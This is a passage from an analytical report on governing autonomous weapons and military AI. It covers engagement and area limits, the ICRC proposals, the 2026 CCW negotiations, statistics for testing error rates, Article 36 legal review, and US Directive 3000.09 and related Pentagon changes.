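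A limit on the *number of engagements* stops the weapon after a set number of attacks. With a limit of one, the weapon in the largest mission would almost certainly attack something, and the chance that the target was a civilian truck would be about 25%. Without a limit, and with enough ammunition, it would attack an average of one civilian truck and three military trucks. The limit prevents many wrongful attacks but, like a smaller area, doesn't make the weapon better at distinguishing civilian trucks from military ones.

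The main benefit of requiring renewed authorisation after a set number of engagements is that it brings a person back into the decision. Norway told the group that this is a very practical way to keep a weapon's results in line with what the commander intended. If the first attack turns out to have hit a civilian van, the commander can end the mission before the weapon attacks another.

The chair had apparently deleted this limit because "scale of operation" already covered it. Norway agreed that it did but wanted the guidance to be as concrete as possible, and Nigeria and the ICRC also asked for the limit to be restored. They were right, because limits on area and duration can't replace it. Suppose the civilian trucks travel in convoys of ten, and one convoy crosses the area in about every ten missions. The average is still one truck per mission, but there are now no trucks in most missions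 and ten in a few. A weapon limited to one attack would hit one truck in the convoy, whereas a weapon without that limit could destroy all ten in minutes.

Finally, the weapon should not make *significant changes to its mission* without human involvement, because such changes could undo the other limits. For example, a weapon that finds no radars in its area might attack trucks parked where a radar used to be, or search the next valley. The December draft mentioned changes through real-time machine learning, in which a weapon alters its own behaviour during a mission.

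The difficulty is deciding which changes are significant. Israel wanted to forbid only changes that would violate IHL, because a lawful update might take place within limits that people had already set. Türkiye understood the near-final wording to allow a weapon to act within parameters that a person had authorised, including for navigation and self-protection. Navigation is easy to accept, since a drone that flies around a storm is still on the same mission. Self-protection is harder to accept, because a drone sent to destroy radars might fire at a gun crew that is shooting at it, which would add people to its targets.

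Israel's test would be too weak, because it would rely on the weapon to determine whether its own change to the mission was lawful. A clearer rule would let a weapon narrow its mission without human approval, for example by skipping a doubtful target, leaving early or searching a smaller area. A person would have to approve any expansion, such as adding a kind of target, extending the boundary or the time, or making more attacks.

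### The ICRC's two proposals

In its August paper, the ICRC asked states to add a ban on autonomous weapons that target people. The ban would cover weapons triggered by the "presence, proximity or contact" of a person, and weapons whose target profile otherwise represents people. The ICRC finds it hard to imagine realistic combat in which such weapons would not create a significant risk of unlawful attacks on civilians and on wounded, sick or surrendering soldiers. It also expects the weapons to spread to police forces, armed groups and criminals.

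The other addition is the rule restricting autonomous weapons to attacking objects that are military by nature, such as tanks and missiles. This would be narrower than the December draft, which referred only to "military objects" and so arguably included a van full of ammunition.

States that opposed new restrictions mostly objected in general terms. Israel and Russia, for example, argued that existing international humanitarian law is sufficient. There are also more specific objections.

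One objection to the by-nature rule is that it rewards an enemy for hiding. An armed group that moves its rockets in ordinary vans would be safe from autonomous weapons, while an army that uses marked military launchers would not. That is true, but the rule would still allow attacks on the vans if a person chose each one. It would hinder an attacker most where jamming prevents a person from making that choice. Civilians driving similar vans nearby are also the people an autonomous weapon would be most likely to kill by mistake.

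Opponents can also ask why a weapon may kill the crew of a tank but not an infantryman beside it, when both are lawful targets. The main difference is that the infantryman can surrender in seconds, and a sensor may not detect the surrender. The distinction is imperfect, since a tank's crew can try to surrender too, and a weapon that recognises only the tank will not detect this.

One hard case for this wording is a weapon whose target profile is a motorcycle moving towards a trench. A motorcycle is an object, but the profile represents its rider. The ICRC's phrase "otherwise represents one or more persons" seems to cover this, though an army could disagree. The by-nature rule would rule out this target either way, since an ordinary motorcycle is not military by nature.

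The ban on targeting people has the stronger case of the two proposals, because none of the other limits solves the problem of surrender. A small area and a short mission reduce the number of civilians exposed to a weapon, but the soldiers it targets may surrender at any time. The by-nature rule is blunter and will sometimes forbid lawful and safe attacks, but inspectors could check compliance by looking at the target profiles stored in the weapon.

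### Ukrainian drones that finish an attack

Jamming often cuts the link between a Ukrainian attack drone and its pilot in the last part of the flight. Some drones therefore carry *terminal guidance* software. The pilot selects a vehicle on the video screen, and the software keeps the drone pointed at that vehicle if the link fails.

Suppose a drone flying at 20 metres per second loses its link 400 metres from a truck, so the pilot cannot control it for the last 20 seconds. The pilot has already chosen the target, the drone can attack only within a narrow strip in front of it, and it can attack only once because it destroys itself. A child might run up to the truck in those 20 seconds and the pilot could not stop the drone, but a gun crew cannot stop a shell already in the air either. Human control is reasonably good in this case if the pilot could see clearly what the truck was before the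 link was lost.

Under the chair's explanation of paragraph 25, this drone seems to fall outside the description because a person chose the specific target. It would fall within the description if the software could also look for another vehicle after losing sight of the first, because the drone could then select a target itself, even on flights where it never did so.

If the truck passes behind a bus, the software in either drone may start following the bus by mistake. The pilot approved an attack on the truck, so even an accidental switch to the bus would change the mission. A good rule would require the software to abort the attack when its confidence that it is following the same object falls too low.

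Now suppose a drone is designed to keep flying after it loses its link and to search 10 square kilometres for half an hour for anything that looks like a military truck. At the rate of civilian traffic in the earlier example, it has a 22% chance of encountering at least one civilian truck that fits this description and that no pilot has looked at. The two drones might differ only in their software, so an update could turn the first into the second overnight.

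Jamming also weakens geographic limits more than time limits. Jammers can disrupt satellite navigation as well as the pilot's link, and a drone that cannot determine its position cannot detect when it has crossed a boundary, but its onboard clock will still work. Where jamming is heavy, the commander should therefore rely more on a short time limit and leave a wide margin between the search area and the nearest village.

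A commander who limits the number of engagements should count all the attacks that an order allows. Fifty single-use drones can each obey a limit of one attack and still make fifty attacks under one order.

The ICRC's proposals would affect Ukraine less than they may seem to. If a pilot chooses a particular soldier or van and the software only completes the attack, the weapon is probably not an autonomous weapon under paragraph 25, and neither proposal would apply. Both would apply to a drone that searches for its own targets, which could still attack tanks but not infantry or requisitioned vans. Ukraine could reasonably object that Russia is unlikely to observe the same restriction. That is a strong argument for a treaty that binds both countries, but a weaker justification for letting drones attack people or objects they mistake for soldiers.

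### Missile defence

Weapons that shoot down incoming missiles and shells, like the naval gun discussed earlier, are usually the easiest autonomous weapons to control. *Increasing Complexity* (2023), by the Dutch peace organisation PAX, gives two of the reasons: the user is beside the weapon and can notice changes nearby, and the target profiles are fixed and simple.

In Geneva, Norway, Ireland and others wanted people to remain able to act on their judgement while a weapon is operating. Singapore objected that this seemed to require constant control, which is impossible in missile defence because a missile can arrive within seconds. Norway replied that people need only be able to apply a judgement to the weapon at the point when the law requires one.

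Norway's version works for missile defence because it doesn't require anyone to approve each interception. But the crew must be able to keep the weapon from firing at an airliner that is about to enter the area, which usually means acting several minutes in advance.

The limits need adjusting, however. Restricting targets to objects that are military by nature causes no difficulty, because the ICRC lists missiles as an example. But a low limit on engagements could be fatal. If the weapon had to wait for new authorisation after one interception, an enemy could defeat it by firing two missiles. A better limit would let the weapon engage a whole salvo and require the crew to check the situation before the next salvo.

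Air-defence crews are more likely to neglect the limit on duration than any other limit, because an attack could come at any time. Suppose a friendly aircraft that the software would misclassify as a missile flies past a battery once every 1,000 hours on average. If the crew leave the battery in automatic mode for 30 days, the chance of at least one such encounter is 51%. If they use automatic mode only during six one-hour alerts, the chance falls to 0.6%. The battery would be just as ready for an expected attack, but slower to respond to one that came without warning.

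Missile defence is therefore a reason for flexible limits, but not for having none. In 2003, Patriots defending against missiles shot down allied aircraft. A simple target profile and a crew beside the weapon were not enough to prevent this in airspace full of friendly aircraft.

### The November Review Conference

The expert group had asked the Review Conference of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons to endorse its elements and decide how the work should continue. Support for negotiations had been growing. In September 2025, 42 countries declared themselves ready to negotiate on the basis of the rolling text, and by 4 September 2026 more than 70 states supported the elements as a basis for negotiations, according to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026).

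Two proposals for the next mandate would have led to a draft treaty. A group of seven countries (Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama) wanted 25 days of negotiations and a draft protocol in 2027. A protocol is an addition to the Convention that binds the states that accept it. Løvold (2026) reports in *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes* that Ambassador Elmer Schialer of Peru, who was to chair the relevant committee, proposed 15 days in each of 2027 and 2028, with a draft protocol by the end. Løvold adds that 163 countries voted on 29 October for a resolution that showed broad support for international controls.

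The conference adopted neither plan. According to Jurist, it ended on 21 November with a mandate for the expert group to draft an international instrument in 2027 and 2028. States will decide only after the drafting whether the instrument should be a binding protocol or a non-binding framework.

All 128 parties to the Convention had to agree, so a few could prevent negotiations on a treaty. Jurist attributes the outcome to opposition from major military powers, including the United States and Russia. The United States preferred voluntary norms, while Russia raised procedural objections and argued that existing law already covers these weapons. In *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’*, Stanciuc (2026) names only Russia as having blocked formal negotiations. China had told the September meeting that it wanted a mandate acceptable to everyone, but did not say there whether the mandate should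 lead to a treaty.

The seven countries were far from isolated. Jurist cites a count by the campaign Stop Killer Robots, which recorded 98 states as supporting a binding instrument or being open to negotiating one. The count comes from a group that campaigns for a treaty, and it includes states that are only open to negotiating, but the 98 still seem to be a large majority of the states that have taken a position.

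Switzerland, which presided over the conference, called the result a "significant step forward". The ICRC regretted the lack of a clear and immediate mandate to negotiate binding rules, and Stop Killer Robots criticised the mandate as diluted and said it delays a ban on weapons that target people. The new mandate goes further than the previous one because the group must now elaborate an instrument, not only the elements of one. But it does not settle the question on which the states disagreed most, and any of them can block a binding protocol again in 2028.

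Leaving the legal form open could help with the drafting, because the United States may accept more precise limits in a text that might turn out to be voluntary than in one that will certainly bind it. But states that want a treaty could weaken the text to keep the United States and Russia on board, and then get a voluntary framework anyway.

Until talks in Geneva produce agreed figures for area, duration and number of engagements, each government has to choose its own. A military that already estimates how many civilians a bomb might kill can also estimate how many civilian trucks an autonomous weapon might encounter in two hours.

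## Testing before and after deployment

A commander who has estimated how many civilian trucks an autonomous weapon will encounter also needs to know how often the weapon misidentifies one as a military truck. Finding this error rate requires testing the weapon rather than relying on the supplier's sales material. Target-generation and decision-support software also needs testing, because its users rarely have time to redo the analysis behind each result.

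### What a test has to show

A useful test result includes the conditions of the test. "Recognises tanks 95% of the time in open country, by day, from below 500 metres" is much more useful to a commander than "recognises tanks 95% of the time", because it lets the commander keep the system out of other conditions.

The pattern of errors can matter more than their number. Suppose one model errs at random in 5% of cases, and another errs in 8% of cases, but only in snow. The second model is less accurate but easier to control, because the commander can stop using it when it snows. The July draft of the Geneva elements reflected this concern. According to the ICRC, it called for testing in "realistic and variable" environments and for systems to identify, select and engage targets in an adequately predictable and reliable way.

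Operators also have to know the system's limits. Testers can check this by showing operators 100 scenes, asking them what the system will do in each, and then running the system to compare. If an operator expects a weapon to ignore ambulances but it attacks those with roof racks, the operator is not in control of it, even if the weapon scores well on average.

Finally, testers have to measure how well people and software perform together. In the earlier example of 1,000 proposals, reviewers who caught 80% of the errors let 20 wrong targets through. Suppose an update cuts the program's error rate from 10% to 4%, but reviewers come to trust it and catch only 30% of the errors. Then 28 wrong targets would get through, even though the software had improved. A test of the software alone would not reveal this.

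### From the training data to the battlefield

The US Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025) says comprehensive testing is no longer feasible for many AI components, partly because a small change in the input can change the output. Testers therefore have to combine several kinds of evidence when, for example, an army is buying software that finds rocket launchers in drone video.

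Testers should check the data first. If 9,000 of the 10,000 training images of launchers come from one desert exercise, the model may have learned to recognise sand rather than launchers. Testers should also make sure that the supplier has not put neighbouring frames of the same video into both the training set and the test set, because the model would then be tested on images almost identical to those it was trained on.

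Simulation lets testers add smoke, rain or a refugee convoy at little cost. DOT&E's *FY 2025 Annual Report* (2026), from the Pentagon office that oversees operational testing, says that live testing across all combat scenarios "is simply not feasible", but that testers must keep checking simulations against physical tests. For example, if a simulation puts the failure rate at 0.1% but the software fails three times in 300 live trials, the simulation is almost certainly wrong, because the chance of three or more failures at that rate is about 0.4%.

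Field trials use real drones with dirty lenses and shaking cameras. They should include cranes, farm machinery and trailers loaded with pipes, because a test range with only launchers cannot produce a false positive.

In *adversarial trials*, a separate team tries to defeat the software with paint, nets, decoys, jamming or false data. The most useful result is the cheapest trick that works. The percentage of attempts that succeed is less useful, because a real enemy will not choose tricks at random.

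*Operator trials* should use the people who will run the system, at the pace and level of fatigue they will face in war. DOT&E wants testers to measure workload, fatigue and frustration, and says surveys are often the only way to do so. Surveys can show that operators feel overloaded, but testers need to plant errors to find out how many the operators miss.

Monitoring continues after deployment. Suppose tests supported a failure rate of 1%, and investigators confirm four failures in the first 100 uses. If the rate were still 1%, four or more failures would occur only about 2% of the time, so the army should suspend the system while it finds out what has changed. A lack of reported failures is much weaker evidence, because perhaps nobody looked for them. Independent investigators should examine a random sample of attacks as well as those that draw complaints.

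Software can do some of the monitoring. A Department of Defense guidebook on autonomous systems (2025) lists *runtime assurance* among its test methods. A simple program monitors a complex one and switches to a safe action, such as flying home, if the complex one exceeds set limits.

Engineers can sometimes prove mathematically that such a simple program will work as specified. The Pentagon's AI guidebook recommends these *formal methods* as a supplement to physical testing. Goussac and Boulanin's SIPRI report, *Responsible Procurement of Military Artificial Intelligence* (2026), cautions that these methods are hard to apply to machine learning. An engineer may be able to prove that a drone will turn back whenever its navigation unit reports that it has reached a boundary, but not that it will recognise every ambulance.

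Retesting after an update should compare the two versions case by case. Suppose the old version gets 20 of 1,000 test scenes wrong and the new one gets 20 different scenes wrong. Both versions have the same score, but what operators know about when to distrust the software is now out of date. Testers also need some fresh scenes each time, because a supplier that repeatedly sees the same scenes will adjust the software to fit them.

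### What 300 successes prove

Suppose the software passes 300 independent trials without a failure. If its true failure rate were 1%, the chance of this would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. Testers can therefore say with 95% confidence that the rate is below about 1%, but not that it is as low as 0.1%.

If a system has no failures in testing, the upper limit on its failure rate, at 95% confidence, is about three divided by the number of trials. Showing that the rate is below 0.1% therefore takes about 3,000 trials without a failure, and each failure raises the number required.

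| Failures in the test | Trials needed to show a rate below 1% | Trials needed to show a rate below 0.1% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | About 300 | About 3,000 |
| 1 | About 475 | About 4,750 |
| 2 | About 630 | About 6,300 |

Even 1% can be far too high, since it means ten failures a day if a force uses the software 1,000 times daily.

Testers must fix the number of trials in advance. Otherwise, a supplier could restart the count after every failure and report only the final run of successes. Software that fails 1% of the time has about a 5% chance of completing 300 trials in a row without failure on a single attempt, but about a 63% chance of doing so at least once in 20 attempts.

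Good software can also fail a small test. If the true failure rate is 0.5%, the software has only a 22% chance of completing 300 trials without a failure. In a test of 630 trials that allows two failures, its chance of passing rises to 39%. Armies that want to avoid rejecting good systems therefore have a reason to pay for larger tests.

The number of trials in a test depends on which error is being measured. If only 30 of the 300 scenes contain a civilian truck, the software has only 30 chances to attack one wrongly, and a perfect score shows only that the rate of such attacks is below about 9.5%. The same limit applies if the army runs ten trials at each of 30 sites and the software either always works or always fails at a given site, because the army then has only 30 independent results.

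New terrain weakens the inference further. Suppose all 300 trials took place in open country, but 20% of real missions are over towns. The trials then provide no upper limit on the failure rate over towns. If the software fails on 15% of those missions, they alone add three percentage points to its overall failure rate, three times the total the trials seemed to allow.

An enemy will also look for failures and then cause them. Suppose the software mistakes a truck carrying a certain arrangement of pipes for a launcher, and one truck in 1,000 carries such a load. A test on 300 randomly chosen trucks has a 74% chance of including none of these. Once the enemy discovers the mistake, it can build hundreds of decoys, perhaps beside houses, making a rare error common. Goussac and Boulanin note that adversaries can develop countermeasures to an AI system within months. Test results should therefore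 expire after a set period, or sooner if the enemy captures a copy of the system.

### Legal review

Tests also supply evidence for the *legal review* required by Article 36 of Additional Protocol I. A state that studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new "weapon, means or method of warfare" must determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances.

The Protocol binds more than 170 states, including Britain, France, Germany, China, Russia and Ukraine. The United States, Israel, India, Pakistan, Iran and Türkiye are not parties. The United States still reviews new weapons as a matter of policy. The ICRC has long argued that every state should do so, because a state cannot reliably obey the law with weapons it has not examined. Each state conducts its own reviews and need not publish them, so outsiders usually can't tell how thorough the reviews are.

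A legal review covers a weapon's normal or expected use and does not approve particular attacks. For an autonomous weapon, the lawyers need test results to judge whether its user can direct it at military targets and limit its effects. If the tests covered only open country, the review should approve the weapon only for use there.

#### Advisory software

Article 36 does not mention software, and states have not settled whether it covers programs that only give advice. On a narrow reading, a program that recommends targets is not a weapon or a means of warfare, because it cannot hurt anyone. On a broader reading, software that determines which buildings an army considers attacking is part of the army's means of warfare, or changes its method of warfare.

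The narrow reading is practical because lawyers would otherwise have to review everything that helps with an attack, including maps, binoculars and word processors. But it would also exempt a program that puts a school on a target list. Only the bomb that hits the school would need review, even if the bomb worked perfectly.

States can review all high-risk advisory software as a matter of policy without waiting for an answer. The threshold proposed earlier is whether a wrong output could misdirect force if everyone believed it, which would include a civilian-harm estimator and exclude the binoculars. Software that sends targets to a weapon without a person's approval is better treated as part of the weapon, and the legal duty then applies.

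#### Software changes

The state should repeat the review if an update changes what the system can attack or propose, where it can operate, or what a person must do before an attack. A security patch does not normally need a lawyer's review, though testers should confirm that it has no other effects.

Retraining a model is harder to classify, because it can change the model's behaviour in unintended ways. Test results can settle most cases. If the new version stays within the limits that the lawyers examined, the state can add the results to the file. If not, the lawyers should repeat their review.

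Testers should compare each version with the last one that the lawyers reviewed, not only with the previous version. If ten successive updates each raise the false-positive rate by a tenth, no single change looks alarming, but together they multiply the rate by about 2.6.

### The Pentagon's test office

The Pentagon's detailed rules for operational and live-fire testing of AI-enabled and autonomous systems, *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024), took effect on 9 December 2024. Less than six months later, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered deep cuts at DOT&E, the office that issued them.

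Congress created DOT&E in 1983 to judge independently whether weapons work in realistic conditions. Hegseth's order cut its authorised civilian posts from 126 to 30, according to Defense News' *Pentagon’s push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026). The number later rose to 45. *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026), by Congress's auditors at the GAO, shows that the office's oversight list shrank from 265 weapons programmes in fiscal year 2024 to 173 in 2025. Despite the shorter list, the office now has nearly four programmes per post, compared with about two before.

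Staff told GAO that they had to take on more programmes, programmes outside their expertise, or both. This loss of expertise could be especially serious for AI. Defense News reports that the office abolished the directorate whose responsibilities included emerging technologies, although it set up new units for cyber and space. As of February 2026, the office oversaw only 15 of about 110 programmes on a fast-track acquisition route, and staff feared that the armed services might use that route to avoid tests required by law.

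Hegseth said in his memo that the reorganisation would save $300 million a year and improve readiness, and GAO found that it did streamline some processes. Some programmes also left the list for ordinary reasons, such as finishing testing or being cancelled. GAO identified a greater risk of undocumented faults but did not identify a case in which a faulty weapon reached troops.

Outsiders are now less likely to spot such a case. By 31 July 2026 the office had removed all its unclassified annual reports from its website, according to a letter from Democratic lawmakers published by the Office of Senator Warren (2026). According to the same letter, the Pentagon had not addressed any of the 13 recommendations GAO made in December 2025 for improving its testing policies. *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* (Oliverio, 2026) reports that a different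 Pentagon office, which oversees the responsible use of AI, had filled only three of its ten posts as of February.

These shortages matter more for AI than for a conventional missile, because AI needs repeated testing. DOT&E's director, Amy Henninger, has told senators that the systems her office tests evolve rapidly "even after fielding". DOT&E already struggles to follow each programme once, and following every update will be harder.

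### Contracts and scenarios

A government can require much of this testing when it buys the software. Goussac and Boulanin argue that armed forces should put testable requirements in their contracts and keep enough expertise to check suppliers' claims independently. They also want governments to publish what they expect of suppliers, including acceptable error rates, documentation and test protocols.

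Publishing the protocol is sensible because suppliers can then design for it from the start. Governments should keep the test images secret, or suppliers could train their models on them. The contract should also let the army test every update before installing it. This is especially important when a supplier sells AI as a continuously updated service, which Goussac and Boulanin say undermines the idea of testing a finished product.

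UNIDIR (2026) has produced a tool for deciding which conditions to test. It announced the tool as a field manual but appears to have released it as the *Scenario Compendium for the Legal, Operational and Technical Analysis* (Persi Paoli, Puscas and Afina, 2026). The compendium describes military operations on land, at sea and in the air. Some take place in a war between two fictional states, Alpha and Beta, and others in a conflict between Alpha and an armed group.

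Each scenario has variables, such as the presence of civilians or the quality of communications, in favourable, adverse and uncertain versions. A government can assess whether an existing weapon could be used lawfully in the scenario. It can also derive technical requirements from the mission, such as how precisely the weapon must stay within a boundary.

The compendium gives no legal conclusions, so two governments can work through the same scenario and reach different ones. The exercise is still useful if they learn where they disagree. UNODA lists four workshops that used the scenarios during the expert group's second 2026 session.

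Discussing a scenario can show how much a test leaves out, though it cannot establish an error rate. Four variables with three possible values each make 81 combinations. Spreading 300 trials evenly would give each combination fewer than four trials, and running 300 trials of every combination would take 24,300. DOT&E recommends statistical *design of experiments*, which means choosing the combinations that provide the most information about which factors matter. Testers might learn from a few dozen trials that fog hardly affects the software but poor communications do, and then concentrate on communications.

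### Pass marks for three systems

The standards below are proposals for one system of each kind. The exact numbers are debatable, but the force should choose them before seeing the test results.

| System | It passes if | It fails automatically if |
|---|---|---|
| Target generation: software that proposes buildings as weapons stores | No more than 12 of 1,000 proposals from the area of use are wrong. Reviewers at normal workload catch at least 170 of 200 planted errors and reject no more than 10% of correct proposals | Reviewers approve a site on the no-strike list |
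| Decision support: a civilian-harm estimator that gives a range | Actual deaths exceed the top of the range in no more than 8 of 300 past attacks. Staff who use it approve no more excessive attacks in an exercise than staff who do not | It treats missing data about a building as evidence that the building is empty |
| Autonomous weapon: a drone that searches a set area for tanks | It attacks nothing in 3,000 varied encounters with civilian vehicles, at least 300 of them live. Operators correctly predict its behaviour in at least 95 of 100 scenes | It attacks outside its area, including when jammers disrupt its navigation |

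For the target generator, 12 errors in 1,000 proposals support a true error rate below 2%, and 170 catches in 200 support a catch rate of at least 80%. At those limits, a headquarters that receives 50 proposals a day would approve a wrong target about once every five days, and one that receives 1,000 would approve about four a day. Software that is acceptable at 50 proposals a day may be unacceptable at 1,000, so its approval should include a daily maximum.

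Testers also need to establish independently what each of the 1,000 buildings is. If they cannot do this in the area of use, the software has not passed.

Even a good harm estimate can be too low for a single attack through bad luck, so the second test measures how often estimates are too low across many attacks. Finding eight such cases in 300 attacks supports a true rate below 5%. The death counts should come partly from independent investigators, because an army that overlooked a family before an attack may overlook them again afterwards. Past attacks are also an imperfect sample because they exclude those that commanders refused to approve.

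The drone's 3,000 encounters support an error rate below 0.1% only if the simulated ones resemble real ones. Testers can check the resemblance against the 300 live encounters, which by themselves support a rate below 1%. A government that cannot afford the full test could approve the drone only for areas where it expects no civilian vehicles.

### When there is no time to test

Commanders can object that soldiers die while a system is being tested. If a new drone would save ten soldiers a day, delaying it five weeks for a trial would mean 350 more deaths. The enemy may also change its tactics during a slow test, which would make the results obsolete.

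Hegseth made a related argument when he announced changes to weapons buying in November 2025: "We mean to increase acquisition risk in order to decrease operational risk." That can be a reasonable trade when the soldiers who bear the risk of a faulty weapon would otherwise go without it, but it is harder to defend when the risk falls on civilians who gain nothing from having the weapon fielded sooner.

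Testing need not take long. Ten drones that each make six test runs a day can complete 300 runs in five days. An army can run image-recognition software on thousands of recorded scenes overnight. Ukraine needs new technology as urgently as any country does, and Goussac and Boulanin report that its state technology initiative, Brave1, supports operational testing as well as rapid development.

When an emergency forces some tests to wait, the army can approve the system provisionally, with limits strict enough to make up for the missing evidence. For example, after 300 successful trials in open country, the army might allow a drone to search for tanks in an evacuated area for 30 days, with someone watching the video and an investigation of every attack. If the results are good, the army can extend the approval. Otherwise, it expires. The drone would not be allowed in towns until testers had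 tried it in one, because missions over open country would not show how it behaves there.

The argument that urgency justifies deploying a system before testing is complete applies least to an army that chooses when to start a war, because it can finish its tests before the first strike.

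## Authorisation and the records that support it

A test report shows how well a system works but doesn't authorise its use. Armed forces give permission at three points: officials approve a system's development and its issue to troops, a commander allows its use on a particular mission, and someone approves each attack.

| Permission | Who should decide | On what information | For how long | What cancels it |
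|---|---|---|---|---|
| Develop and field the system | Senior officials outside the office that wants it | Test results, the legal review, and the conditions both covered | Until a fixed date, such as a year after approval | An update that changes its behaviour, a run of failures, or an enemy capturing a copy |
| Use it on a mission | The commander of the operation | The system's approved limits, civilians in the area, and the number of trained reviewers | Days or weeks | A move to new terrain, a shortage of reviewers, or the end of the fielding approval |
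| Carry out an attack | Whoever holds target engagement authority | The target file, the harm estimate and a recent check | Minutes or hours | New information, the end of the time limit, or the loss of either earlier permission |

Each permission has to stay within the limits of the one before it. If officials approved a drone only for open country, a commander cannot approve it for a town, however urgent the mission.

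With an autonomous weapon, the last two permissions can merge, because activating the weapon approves every attack it then makes. The person who activates it therefore needs the information in the last two rows, except that a forecast of what the weapon will encounter replaces the target file.

### Directive 3000.09

The best-known rules on fielding are in the US Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), usually called Directive 3000.09, which replaced a 2012 version. It defines an autonomous weapon system as one that, once activated, "can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator". A semi-autonomous weapon is intended to engage only individual targets or specific groups of targets that an operator has selected. The chair of the Geneva talks made almost the same distinction between specific groups and general categories in September 2026.

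The Geneva group understood its description to depend on what a system can do, whereas the directive's categories depend partly on how the department intends to use it. For example, a drone's software might be able to search for a new target, even though the army intends to use the drone only to finish an attack that a pilot has begun. The drone would probably be autonomous under the Geneva description and semi-autonomous under the directive.

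The directive's central design standard is "appropriate levels of human judgment", the American phrase discussed earlier. The directive does not define "appropriate". According to the Congressional Research Service (2026), which advises Congress, the standard does not require a human in the loop. Someone need only judge the conditions where the weapon will be used and decide to deploy it, after which it can act by itself. The service's *Defense Primer* (2026) adds that US policy does not prohibit lethal autonomous weapons, contrary to a number of news reports.

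Other parts of the standard are easier to test. A weapon must complete its engagements within a time and area consistent with what its commander and operator intended. If it can't, it must stop or request further input. Its controls must show trained operators what the weapon is doing and how to switch its functions on and off.

#### Senior review

An autonomous weapon normally needs approval twice, before formal development and again before fielding. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must approve it both times. The under secretary for research and engineering must also approve development, and the under secretary for acquisition must also approve fielding.

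At the earlier stage, the reviewers check the design, the testing plans and a preliminary legal review. At the later stage, they check that the legal review is complete, that tests have shown the weapon works in realistic conditions, that operators understand its limits, and that someone will monitor it for changes in its surroundings, data and use. A modified weapon must go through both stages again if its algorithms, missions, targets, surroundings or expected enemy countermeasures differ substantially from those approved.

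Requiring three signatures makes it harder for one office that favours a weapon to get it approved. But the directive sets no expiry date for approvals, so an approval can stay in force after the evidence for it no longer applies, if the weapon stays the same while the conditions of the war change. The monitoring requirement helps only if someone acts on the findings.

#### Exemptions and waivers

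Weapons exempt from the senior review include semi-autonomous weapons and supervised weapons that defend bases, ships or vehicles against sudden or massed attacks by engaging *materiel* (equipment rather than people). Exempt weapons still need a legal review and realistic testing. It is reasonable to let the defensive weapons fire by themselves because they must respond quickly, but that is a poor reason to review them less. The exemption would apparently cover a Patriot battery defending a base against missiles, and Patriots doing similar work killed three allied airmen in 2003.

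The directive does not apply to mines, cyber capabilities, unarmed platforms or systems that are not weapons. Maven therefore falls outside it as long as people decide what to do with its recommendations. Human Rights Watch (2023) points out that the directive also does not bind the Central Intelligence Agency, which has played an active role in armed drone operations.

The deputy defence secretary can waive the senior review in cases of "urgent military need". The directive sets no maximum length for a waiver. The waiver clause covers only the review and its approvals, so the weapon must still allow for human judgement. The Emerging Technology Observatory records a legislative provision that requires the defence secretary to notify Congress's defence committees of each waiver within 30 days. The notice must give the reasons for the waiver, a description of the weapon and the waiver's expected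 duration.

The public knows little about how the reviews work in practice. DefenseScoop (2023) found the Pentagon unwilling to discuss them months after the new version took effect. Secrecy about a weapon's sensors is reasonable, but an enemy would learn very little from the numbers of weapons reviewed, rejected and waived.

The directive also requires regional and other combatant commanders to use a weapon on missions only in ways consistent with its testing, training and approval. They may not use an exempt weapon for a non-exempt purpose without the senior review. For example, if a gun is approved for shooting down drones over a base, a commander would need that review before using it to hunt for vehicles outside the base.

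### Rewriting the directive in 2026

President Trump's June memorandum gave the Pentagon 90 days to update the directive and ordered a review every year. The deadline passed on 3 September, and no revised version appears to be public. Annual reviews make sense for technology that changes this quickly, but they also give officials a yearly chance to loosen the rules without a vote in Congress.

Gallego (2026), a Democratic senator from Arizona, objected to the deadline mainly because of the danger to Americans. The senator asked how the new version would prevent autonomous weapons and targeting recommendations from causing friendly fire, and warned that an incident could lead a host country to restrict American bases or flights, which would give an adversary a reason to cause such an incident by manipulating a hastily fielded system. This argument should matter even to officials who care little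 about foreign civilians.

Tan's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (2026) called for updating the existing definitions. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* went further and proposed treating the software that connects detection to attack as a weapon system in its own right. That could bring some software like Maven under senior review, which would be a large improvement if the Pentagon kept the review strict, but the reviewers would need many more staff.

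#### Autonomous Warfare Command

On 30 September, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced a new command to speed up the adoption of drones and robots (Vincent, 2026, *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command*). It is due to start work by 1 October 2027 under a four-star commander. Each armed service will contribute a component command (Myers and Tucker, 2026, *Hegseth, service secretaries discuss ‘generational change’ of Autonomous Warfare Command*).

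Hegseth wants to "fuse procurement with operations", so that troops, engineers and companies can adapt weapons together. A crew whose drone keeps mistaking tractors for launchers could then tell the engineers the same day. But this also brings the permission to field a weapon closer to the permission to use it, and a headquarters that needs drones for next week's operation is badly placed to judge whether they are ready. The directive's senior review would still be required, unless the revised version weakens it.

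Creating the Autonomous Warfare Command requires legislation. A 30 November Pentagon memo set a deadline of 31 December for consulting Congress on the powers the command would need. If Congress does not pass legislation, the defence secretary "can delegate available authorities as necessary", according to the memo as quoted in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026). Much of the change could therefore happen without a vote in Congress.

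#### Counter-drone approvals

Hegseth has also told officials to record any delay or denial of a request to use counter-drone weapons as a "risk of inaction" and report it to a central task force. The instruction is in a 5 November memo described in *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance* (Vincent, 2026). Under the same memo, completed legal reviews go to the Pentagon's general counsel through the task force's legal adviser.

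Drones over American bases are a serious problem, and an official who delays a defence for months should have to explain why. But a record that covers only the risks of refusing will push officials towards approval. It will show who blocked a jammer near an airport, but may not show who approved one too quickly until an aircraft is in trouble. The task force should require a short statement of the risks of approving and of refusing for every decision, including approvals.

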